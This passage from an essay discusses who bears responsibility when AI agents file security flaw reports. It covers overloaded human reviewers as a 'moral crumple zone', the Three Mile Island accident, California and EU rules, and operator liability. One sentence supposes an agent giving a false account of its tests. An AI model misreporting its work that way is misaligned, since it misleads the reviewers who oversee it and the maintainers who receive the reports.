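Suppose a company's only reviewer has to approve 100 flaw reports in an eight-hour day. That leaves less than five minutes for each, though even the quickest checks at curl took half an hour. If a bad report goes out, the reviewer's name will still be beside it in the log.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, a person with little control over events can take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

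One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame fell on the control-room staff, although a light on their panel had led them to think a stuck-open valve was closed. A reviewer who relies on an agent's false account of its tests would be in a similar position.

Recipients still have good reasons to want a person's name. A ban is harder to evade when the recipient knows who the operator is. A named person can also explain findings, correct them or stop sending new ones.

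Some people also behave better once they hear from those who receive their work. Lee reports that many researchers on HackerOne hadn't realised how their submissions affected the teams reading them, and that they adjusted once they understood. Lee gives no figures for this. Recipients can't give this kind of feedback if they don't know who runs the agent.

Whether it is fair to blame the person who signed depends on what that person controlled. Someone who runs an agent alone chose it, instructed it and can switch it off, so they are not taking the blame for anybody else. In a company, a manager may choose the agent, decide how many reports it produces and set the time allowed for review. If the reviewer can't reject a report without getting into trouble, or can't pause the queue when it grows too long, the reviewer's signature mainly protects the manager from blame.

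The laws described above partly avoid this problem. Assembly Bill 316 applies to whoever developed, modified or used the AI, which would normally include the company. Under Article 50(4), the company can hold editorial responsibility while an employee does the review. Article 26 requires overseers to have real authority, but only for high-risk systems.

A company could record who set the reviewer's workload as well as who approved each report. If a bad report went out, an investigator would then see whether a manager had allowed, for example, five minutes for a job that takes an hour.

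An alternative is to drop the signature requirement and make the operator pay for every harmful release, whatever checks it used. The operator could then rely on an automated check where that works better than a person, and would have no reason to employ an inattentive reviewer just to satisfy a rule. This could work well when the harm is large, money can repair it and the operator is easy to find. But few maintainers would sue over an afternoon lost to a false report, and payment can't make the details of an unfixed flaw secret again once attackers have copied them.
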